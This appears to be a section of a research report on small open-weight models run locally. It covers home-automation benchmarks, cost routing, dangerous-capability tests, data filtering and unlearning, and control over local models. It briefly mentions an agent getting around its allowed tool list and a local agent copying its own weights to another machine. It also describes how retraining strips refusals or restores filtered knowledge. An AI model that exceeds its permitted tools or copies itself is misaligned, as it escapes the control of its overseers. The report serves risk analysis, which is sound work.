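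They ran seven local models (0.8 to 26 billion parameters, all at 4 bits) on a DGX Spark and two Anthropic models through the API. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for the best all-round local model and the two API models.

| Call | What the model does | Cases | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Sorts the request into one of four kinds | 36 | 91.7 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
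| Home Assistant action | Picks an operation, such as listing devices | 28 | 96.4 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Device control | Turns a command into actions on specific devices | 116 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 99.1 |
| Planning | Designs small agents to carry out a standing rule | 50 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Code generation | Writes the Python code for those agents | 50 | 80.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| All | | 280 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 95.4 |

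Gemma clearly differed from both API models only in code generation. Sonnet solved ten coding cases that Gemma failed, and Gemma solved none that Sonnet failed. Gemma did well on code that resembled ordinary Python and lost most of its points on functions specific to Wactorz, even though the prompt explained them with examples.

Kasnesis and colleagues describe the models as statistically indistinguishable on the other four kinds of call, but this does not show that they are equally good. On device control, Sonnet solved five cases that Gemma failed, and Gemma solved none that Sonnet failed. Sonnet is probably better at device control, though 116 cases are too few to confirm it.

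The smallest models handled device control badly, either acting on impossible requests or failing to act on valid ones. Gemma 4 E2B acted on 87 per cent of requests for devices the building did not have. Qwen3.5 0.8B did nothing in all 116 cases, and its score of 34 per cent came entirely from requests where doing nothing was right. Qwen3.5 4B also did nothing on most of the commands it should have carried out, and scored lower than the 2-billion-parameter version. Constrained decoding would not have solved the problem of acting on impossible requests, because 53 of the 70 actions that models ordered in response to them named a real device in the building, but the wrong one.

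The researchers then gave 46 requests to a live installation in each of three set-ups, and a person judged the results. When Sonnet handled every call, 40 requests succeeded. When it handled only planning and code generation, 39 succeeded, and the API bill fell from $2.47 to $0.70. When everything ran locally, 36 succeeded. The losses in that last step all came from requests for scheduled or standing rules, but a difference of three requests in a single run could easily be due to chance. The fully hosted system also made mistakes that the other two avoided. For example, when asked to turn on the lights whenever a certain door opened, a door that had no sensor, it switched on every light in the house at once.

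The person judging knew which set-up was running, and three of the four researchers work for Waldiez, the company that publishes Wactorz. The researchers also corrected a few of the expected answers after seeing the models' output, although they report that this slightly favoured the hosted model. They released all the records, so outsiders can check the judgements.

Speed is a more practical objection. Gemma 4 12B was the most accurate local model at device control, but it took 14 seconds per command, compared with 3 for Sonnet. That is a long time to wait for a light to turn on. Wactorz sends a list of every device in the building with each command, about 28,000 tokens with Sonnet's tokenizer. It puts the user's request before this list, so the software running the model can't reuse the list's key-value cache from the previous command. Putting the list first would probably make the local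 model much faster. It could also lower the API bill, since providers often charge less for repeated text at the start of a prompt.

### Routing between local and API models

Routing means sending some calls to a local model and others to an API. In Wactorz, the type of each call is known before it is made, so the owner can assign a model to each type in a settings file. This takes no extra computation, but a difficult device command goes to the same model as an easy one.

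The alternative is to choose a model for each request. A router, usually another model, can estimate the difficulty in advance, or the local model can try first and the software can pass the request on if the answer fails a check. Either method can adapt to hard cases, but can also send a request to the wrong model. In *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026), a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, 87 per cent of respondents used several models together. They most commonly chose between them by type of task (44 per cent), and only 11 per cent chose by cost.

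The next table applies several fixed assignments to the 280 test cases. The third row combines the separate results for each kind of call. Kasnesis and colleagues did not report this combined policy.

| Calls sent to Claude Sonnet 5 | Correct | API cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 267 (95.4%) | $12.13 |
| Planning and code generation | 263 (93.9%) | $2.15 |
| Code generation only | 265 (94.6%) | $0.42 |
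| None, best local model for each kind of call | 257 (91.8%) | $0 |
| None, Gemma 4 26B for everything | 254 (90.7%) | $0 |

Sending planning to Sonnet cost $1.73 and produced two more failures than leaving it with Gemma. Choosing a different local model for each kind of call passed only three more cases than using Gemma throughout, and even that gain is doubtful because the same cases were used to choose the models. Nearly all the benefit of routing in this system comes from sending code to a stronger model and keeping device control on a local one, since device control would otherwise account for 81 per cent of the API bill.

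### What mistakes and checks cost

The money saved by running a local model has to be weighed against its extra mistakes. On the 116 device-control cases, Gemma 4 12B saved $9.86 compared with Sonnet but made four more mistakes, so the owner saves about $2.50 for each extra mistake. Saving that much is worth switching on a lamp in the wrong room, but not leaving the front door unlocked. An owner might therefore let the local model control the lights, and either send lock commands to the API or require confirmation for them.

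Checking every local answer with Sonnet would remove the saving. To judge whether the local model picked the right device, Sonnet would have to read the whole device list again, and reading the list accounts for nearly all of the 8.5 cents a command costs. Haiku could check for about 2 cents, but it made more mistakes on these cases than the local model. A cheaper check would show Sonnet only the request and the chosen device. At the price of the short intent calls, that would cost about 0.2 cents and should catch a light switched on in place of a television. But it could not catch a command that the local model wrongly ignored, because Sonnet would not be shown the device that the command referred to.

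Routing errors can also cost more than the routing saves. Suppose a router handles 100 coding requests and the local model would fail 20 of them, which was Gemma's failure rate. The router sends Sonnet 16 of those 20, along with 8 of the 80 that the local model could handle. At 0.84 cents each, these 24 requests cost $0.20, compared with $0.84 for sending Sonnet all 100. If the router costs as much per request as an intent call, it adds $0.17. The owner saves $0.47 but is left with four broken programs. Repairing even one would take more than $0.47 worth of anyone's time, so all the code should go to Sonnet.

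Having a person check the output is the most expensive kind of check. In the live test, moving everything except planning and code generation to local models saved 3.8 cents per request, which pays for about seven seconds of a person's time at $20 an hour. AgentFloor's figure of a fifteenfold saving per passed task also leaves out the cost of that time. If nobody needs to check more than before, a household making 50 such requests a day would save about $700 a year, before paying for the machine and its electricity.

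### Three developers' experience

Software developers have written most of the detailed accounts of local models. The three developers described here used different machines and judged success by different standards, but all would give a local model routine work and not let it do anything important unsupervised.

Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters in his small infrastructure-software company. He reports that the graphics card, an RTX 6000 Pro, paid for itself within two or three months. Replacing a $200-a-month coding plan would save only $600 in three months, far less than the price of the card, so he is probably comparing it with API prices, which can be much higher for heavy use. He notes that Uber caps its developers' spending at $1,500 a month for each tool.

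Even so, he still uses Claude and OpenAI's Codex for most of his work. He does not trust the local model unsupervised because it gets stuck in endless loops and makes things up, and he finds these problems worst when the model is compressed to fit a consumer card. He uses a workstation card with far more memory, so someone with a 24 GB card will probably have more trouble than he did. He also doubts that benchmark scores apply to his work. Qwen3.6 27B scored 77.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 88.6 for Claude Opus 4.8, but that test consists of Python repairs, and his company writes distributed systems in Go.

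Boykis (2026) gives a more favourable account in *Running local models is good now*. Using Gemma 4 26B on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB of memory, she put local agentic coding at about 75 per cent of the accuracy and speed of frontier models. The figure is an impression, and it combines speed with accuracy. At 75 per cent of the speed, an answer takes a third longer, which is often acceptable. But if a frontier model completed 80 per cent of her tasks, a local model with three quarters of that accuracy would complete 60 per cent and fail twice as often.

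Her tasks were modest, by her own account. The agent turned a Python script into a small set of modules, corrected type hints, wrote unit tests and set up a basic recommendation system. She runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment where it can't touch the rest of her files, run Python or browse the web. These limits make mistakes less harmful but prevent the agent from testing the Python it writes. She usually judges a local model by whether she feels the need to check its answers against an API model. That is a reasonable guide to convenience, but it wouldn't catch wrong answers that are stated confidently.

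A third developer wrote down the correct answers to 138 checks before running three sizes of Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory. Every model passed at least 13 of the 14 checks on tool calls, including some where the right choice was to call nothing. In the only failure, the 12-billion-parameter model made a valid call but gave the wrong owner for the software repository it was asked about. The models also extracted facts from sentences into a fixed format almost perfectly.

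The smallest model, E4B, was less reliable at precise work, passing only two of six checks on regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text) and five of eight on database queries. The larger models were not run on these checks because the laptop had too little free memory by then. On the 87 checks run on all three sizes, each model passed between 80 and 84, with little sign that the larger models were better.

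Switching on the reasoning mode raised E4B's score on database queries from five to eight out of eight, and its score on a short agent task from three to five out of six. But with reasoning on, the 26-billion-parameter model wrote only five working JavaScript functions out of ten in 14 minutes, compared with all ten in 51 seconds without it. It may have reached its token limit before finishing, which is also the suspected reason why the largest Qwen3 model did worse with reasoning in AgentFloor. An owner can easily check whether reasoning helps by running a few typical jobs in both modes.

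These accounts agree fairly well with the home-automation study. Local models of about 26 billion parameters handled sorting, extraction and ordinary tool calls, but had more trouble with unfamiliar code. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the developers used the same model family as Kasnesis and colleagues, and because nobody has collected accounts from people who tried local models and went back to an API.

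### How much work small open models do

No available figure measures how much work people do with small models on their own machines. Downloads are the easiest thing to count. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Models under 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75 per cent of downloads. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the models from six other organisations combined.

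A download in this count is any request for the model's files. Automated software tests that fetch a small model every night add hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that fetches a model once and serves a million customers adds one. Many local users also get compressed copies from third parties, which a count of the original developers' releases can miss. According to Hugging Face (2026), independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 to 39 per cent in the years up to 2025, and many of these developers compress and repackage other people's models.

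Hosting companies can measure use directly, in tokens, but only for models on their own or their partners' servers. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hundreds of models. Open-weight models of all sizes handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. More than half of the open models' tokens were for role-play and other creative dialogue, and 15 to 20 per cent were for programming. In one week in mid-2026, the open share reached 69.1 per cent of tokens from named models, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026). People who want only Claude or GPT can buy access directly from the developer, so open models' share is probably higher on OpenRouter than in the market as a whole.

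Models under 15 billion parameters lost share on OpenRouter during 2025, while those of 15 to 70 billion gained. This doesn't show that people stopped using small models, because the middle group includes the 20- to 35-billion-parameter models that now fit on a consumer card. Aubakirova and colleagues also point out that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, and OpenRouter doesn't record that use. Tokens are also a crude measure of work. Switching off a lamp through Wactorz takes 28,000 tokens of input, while writing a program for it takes about 800.

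We also can't infer how an open model performs locally from how it performs when hosted. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that companies hosting a model under the same name differed in speed, reliability, context length and supported features. A user who is happy with a hosted Qwen model may be relying on a longer context than a laptop can hold.

Surveys cover both kinds of use but usually don't separate them. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but only 51 per cent of the open-model users had them in production, compared with 63 per cent of the closed-model users. So about 40 per cent of all respondents ran an open model in production, and about 45 per cent ran a closed one. The open models could be any size and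 run on anyone's servers.

The most direct evidence of people running models themselves comes from an internet scan reported in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which found 175,108 publicly reachable machines running Ollama over 293 days. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, and 72 per cent of the model files used 4-bit formats, which is consistent with the memory limits of ordinary hardware. But 32 per cent of the machines belonged to large cloud companies, and 36 per cent appeared only once. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, so the scan missed everyone who kept that setting, presumably including most home users.

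About 48 per cent of the machines advertised support for tool calls, which shows only that the model accepts descriptions of tools. The scan could not establish how many owners had connected any tools, though SentinelLABS treats the advertised support as a sign that the machines can run code and reach other systems.

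## Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards

A model that can use tools can also use them for someone who wants to do harm. Governments and developers therefore test how much models could help with attacks on computer networks or with biological weapons, and how well safeguards prevent such help.

In cybersecurity, government evaluators have concentrated on the strongest open-weight models, which are all far too large for a consumer graphics card such as the RTX 5090, with its 32 GB of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, they would take up 1.4 TB and 800 GB respectively. GLM-5.2 is also much too large.

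### Government tests in cybersecurity

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open and closed models. The paper covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. A technically trained person with little security experience could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight need an expert.

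GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. GLM-5.2 performed similarly to the closed models at all four difficulty levels, although eight tasks are too few to establish this for expert work.

UK AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 sequential steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in cybersecurity when it came out. UK AISI puts the two open models' overall lag at 4 to 7 months, but DeepSeek's lag on this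 network was at least seven months and probably longer.

Lags may be longer on the network because small weaknesses add up over many steps, as in the earlier calculation for long tasks. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing each step and stops at the first one it fails. On average, it would complete 11 of the 32 steps if that chance were 92 per cent, and 27 if it were 99 per cent.

UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, mainly because it has only a few simulated networks but many short tasks. It is also unclear from a model's progress why it stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. Since the steps come in sequence, one missing skill can keep a model from reaching later steps it could have completed. The same gap would make it fail only a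 few of the 70 short tasks.

UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have narrowed since, but the earlier figure comes from unpublished internal tests and the new one from only two models. UK AISI also warns that the result does not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought unusually large jumps in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from just before those jumps.

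Lower prices may offset part of the lag. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost about as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. Extra attempts would help an attacker if the failures were random, but not if the model failed at the same step every time.

### Kimi K3 and later estimates

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses the same network, along with ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that measure how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models. The ExploitBench average for the American models comes from The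 Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks that reached the most severe level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent. But that success shows that an open-weight model can attack a small, weakly defended network without human help once someone has given it initial access. The simulation is easier than a real network because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

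UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary, and they derived Kimi K3's overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The public can't use those models without the safeguards, so someone whose requests would be blocked might get more help from a weaker open model.

The gap in cybersecurity looks large for a model that does so well on general tests. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude, as an American official has alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those answers would contain little about such attacks. This explanation is unproven, and weakness on long tasks could also account for part of the gap. Even so, open models have improved quickly. In November 2025, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking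 only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics.

The joint assessment reports differences in scores, but two other sources estimate the lag in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its cyber index, stood where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months in a study with 291 tasks. Both figures fall within UK AISI's range. Because they come from different tests, the higher figure in October does not show that the gap has widened again, but it does not suggest further narrowing either.

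Cyber ability also has practical consequences in models below the frontier. Epoch AI reported later that month that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders may therefore have less time to deliver a fix after publishing it.

### What carries over to small models

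None of these results shows what a 30-billion-parameter model can do. On Epoch AI's general index, limiting the comparison to models that fit on one graphics card roughly doubled the lag, from six months to a year. If the same were true in cybersecurity, small models would trail by about a year. The lag could be longer on a simulated network, because small models fall further behind on long tasks.

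Slow hardware would further limit small open-weight models. Lyptus found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million let it complete tasks that take people 10.5 hours, up from 3.1. A consumer card that generates 80 tokens a second would need two weeks to generate the 100 million tokens allowed on UK AISI's network. Much of an agent's total is text it reads, which the card processes faster than it generates text, but an attacker would still wait a long time for each attempt.

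OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the question of small models, though it tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models. That model, gpt-oss-120b, needs about 60 GB at 4 bits, too much for a consumer card. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical experts, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model at the "High" level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

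The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two scored about the same. The retrained model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3, and no model completed any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and giving up too early. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field.

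This is useful evidence about gpt-oss-20b, which is smaller and less capable than the model OpenAI tested, although retraining the 20b model itself might have produced unexpected results. It is much weaker evidence about the small models of 2026. By April of that year, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which fits on one graphics card, matched o3 by the threshold method used earlier in the lag estimates. A general score doesn't measure ability in biology, but an older model's score below o3 doesn't show that a small model in o3's range is safe. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

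Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer come from other companies, with different training data and methods, so the gpt-oss result can't replace tests of either. In a safety report on such a model, the most important detail is which version the developer tested. Wallace and colleagues point out that reports on earlier Gemma and Llama models estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A refusal rate measures how the model behaves as published, not what it could do after someone has altered it and connected it to tools. Ordinary tool-use tests don't measure that either, even when the scores are high.

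### Safeguards in the weights and on the server

Every copy of a model carries the safeguards its developer built into the weights. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model learns as little of it as possible.

Other safeguards work only while someone other than the user controls access to the model. A provider can monitor requests for misuse, run classifiers (separate models that screen inputs and outputs), check customers' identities, ban accounts and withdraw a faulty version. A company that hosts an open-weight model can do the same for its own customers. Safeguards run by hosts matter most for models such as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves. A developer can also publish a classifier alongside the weights, which would help owners who want to screen requests. However, *Open Technical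 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone running the model can leave the classifier out.

People who hold the weights can undo refusal training, and even when left in place it was not much of an obstacle in the large open models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally in UK AISI's tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 also assisted with attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, though it seemed harder to manipulate through prompts than other Chinese open models. CAISI adds that users can get around an open model's safeguards by hosting it themselves, even if the model resists manipulation through prompts.

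Researchers have tried to make safe behaviour last longer by teaching it earlier. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models that learned during pretraining to reflect on whether a request was safe. After hostile retraining, these models still rarely complied with unsafe requests, while two comparison models complied more than 75 per cent of the time. But the retraining data included a small number of each model's original safety examples, which an attacker would have no reason to include. The result is therefore more relevant to models that customers retrain on a company's servers than to models anyone can download.

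### Removing knowledge from the training data

Filtering training data could last longer than refusal training because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge, which a model trained to refuse still has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones did not receive less training.

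The researchers identified the documents using a list of telltale terms, such as "pathogen", which another model compiled from about 24,000 texts on the subject. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used for the final stage of training, passed suspect documents to a small classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

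WMDP-Bio, the standard test of the missing knowledge, has four-option multiple-choice questions. Blind guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse.

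The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject. It failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on unrelated text, as an owner might do for innocent reasons. The same retraining did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

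O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a high barrier. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre cards, which would cost about $85 at the rental price used in AgentFloor's calculation. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the texts and questions behind WMDP cost over $200,000 to produce. Those are a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, which may need rarer expertise to produce.

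The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, and did not train any of the models to follow instructions. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on far more data might learn the same facts from the few relevant documents a filter misses.

### Newer experiments on filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering training data works better as models grow. They removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computing to match a model trained with whole documents removed,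 and less than 1/7,000 to match one trained with individual medical tokens removed.

Models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. The models trained with token filtering could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases a common worry that a model needs to understand a dangerous subject to recognise what it should refuse.

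A model that lacks much of the knowledge on a subject may still learn it with little retraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much retraining a filtered model needed to predict text on the missing subject as well as an unfiltered one. Both compared filtering with an unlearning method meant to suppress the knowledge after training. *DETER* applied this method to an already filtered model.

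| Experiment | Parameters | Missing subject | Retraining tokens, filtering | Retraining tokens, unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million | 13 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | 0.15 million |

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. This does not necessarily undermine *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether a model could answer factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical research papers, and a model can get better at this by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style, without learning many facts.

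The choice of text probably also explains much of the difference between the two rows of the table. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages, so a little retraining on research papers gave the filtered model an advantage in style. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, so their unfiltered model had already learned the style. Measuring both factual answers and text prediction during the same retraining would show how quickly the knowledge itself returns.

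Glarou and Jaggi's results still weaken the case for filtering on its own. The number of tokens needed to catch up fell slightly with model size, from 0.13 million in their smallest model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering leaves a larger gap in larger models, but that gap may not take more tokens to close.

Their own method adds active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. At 1.03 billion parameters, this raised the retraining needed to 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as much as with filtering alone, compared with 3 times in the smallest model. That is still only 0.01 per cent of the tokens used in the original training, so the extra computing would be negligible for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues had instead tried mixing false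 information about the subject into the last stage of training, and found no convincing benefit.

Shilov and colleagues studied a more practical problem, the documents that a filter misses. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, filtering out the Spanish became much less effective when the filter missed even a few Spanish stories. Stricter filters, however, remove more irrelevant documents. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of those it flagged were relevant.

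Their alternative is to reserve part of the network for the unwanted subject, train only that part on documents known to cover the subject, and then delete it. Much of what the model learns from documents on the subject that were not identified also ends up in that part. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens, the same as for the stricter filter. The method made training on general knowledge about 6 per cent less efficient.

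OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that cutting only part of the biology data from training does little to weaken a model's biology ability. The company roughly halved several biology datasets, but found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction. Halving a dataset leaves many facts in place, since the same fact usually appears in many documents.

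Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that removing a whole scientific field can have a lasting effect, while filtering for toxic language or a narrow topic does not. They leave open whether filtering can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing that knowledge might also make the model worse at programming, one of the main uses of small models.

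### When a tool supplies the missing knowledge

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so it complemented filtering. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

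A search tool can supply such text automatically. In the *Search-R1* experiments described earlier, search raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score by 10 to 14 points. Search can provide facts that a developer removed from a small model as well as those the model had no room to store. OpenAI's study is consistent with this, since Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the retrained model's improvement in biology to its web browser and to its no longer refusing requests.

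O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is good when the answer is a single fact on one page, but weaker when someone needs to find many sources, resolve conflicts between them and turn them into a plan, because a capable model could save a novice much of that work. Small models are still unreliable at combining sources, as AgentFloor found even with simple tools and harmless subjects. Filtering may therefore protect better in small models than in large ones for now, but that advantage will shrink as small models improve at research.

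## Who can control a model that runs locally

A provider can control a closed model because every request passes through the provider's machines. When a model runs locally, nothing has to leave the owner's machine, so the owner gains most of that control and some of it disappears. The table shows who holds each means of control.

| Means of control | API-only model | Model on the owner's machine |
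|---|---|---|
| Access | The provider, by account, identity or country | Anyone who has the file |
| Logging | The provider, for every request | The owner, who can switch it off |
| Misuse detection | The provider, across all its customers | Nobody, unless the owner installs it |
| Updates | The provider, for everyone at once | The owner, who can also refuse them |
| Withdrawal | The provider, or a government acting through it | The developer, for new downloads only |
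| Pricing | The provider | Nobody; the owner pays for hardware and electricity |
| Deletion of copies | The provider, unless someone has stolen the weights | Each owner, for one copy |

An open-weight model on a hosting company's servers is easier to control than one that runs locally, but harder to control than an API-only model. The host can ban a customer, but that customer can go to another host or, if the model is small, run it at home.

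### From access to deletion

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. If Google received such an order for Gemma 4, it could stop its own downloads, but every existing copy would still work.

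An owner's log can be more complete than a provider's, because the harness can record every tool call and its result. But the owner can edit or delete the log, so investigators may find nothing after an attack. There is also no provider watching the requests when a model runs locally. An API provider can compare accounts, so if someone splits an attack into twenty harmless-looking requests across five accounts, the provider may notice that the accounts share a payment card.

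UK AISI lists one benefit of open weights as stability, since providers can't change or retire a model that people depend on. A hospital that has tested a model can keep that exact version for years, but the version's faults remain too. Suppose a developer discovers that text on a web page can take over its agent. An API provider can correct this for all customers the same day, while the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and ask owners to install it.

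Prices and usage limits also restrain misuse, because they make thousands of attempts expensive. The owner of a local machine pays almost nothing for another attempt. A graphics card drawing 500 watts uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, so the machine's speed limits the owner far more than the cost does.

Even a restricted release can be impossible to take back. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta shared the weights only with researchers it had approved, but a week later someone leaked them onto a file-sharing network. A locally run agent with access to a terminal may also be able to copy its own weights file to another machine, which an agent running through an API normally can't do because it has no access to the file.

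### What others still control

A developer's training choices stay in every copy of a model. In *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive*, Buntz (2026) describes running the model on a MacBook with no account or cloud service. He asked it whether Taiwan or mainland China produces better oolong tea. Its reasoning began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Its answer repeated that statement and concluded that all the tea was wonderful.

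An owner can notice a political answer like that and retrain the model, but other choices are harder to spot. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. Someone who relies on such a model for programming would have to test for this, because they can't tell how the model will behave just by looking at its weights.

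Download sites can remove a model or add a warning. This would stop many casual users, but not anyone who already has a copy or knows where to find another. Hardware companies have a slower influence, because they decide how much memory to put in consumer graphics cards, which limits how large a local model can be. They don't normally know what a card is running after they sell it.

The services a local agent connects to probably have the most useful remaining control over it. The agent can write anything on its own machine, but it needs an account with someone else to send a payment, change a company's records or publish software. A bank can demand confirmation, and an employer can limit the account's permissions, as Bechard and colleagues recommended after their agent got around its list of tools. These controls work equally well for open and closed models, but they do not help when the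 harm needs no account, as when a model explains a dangerous procedure or attacks a badly protected server.

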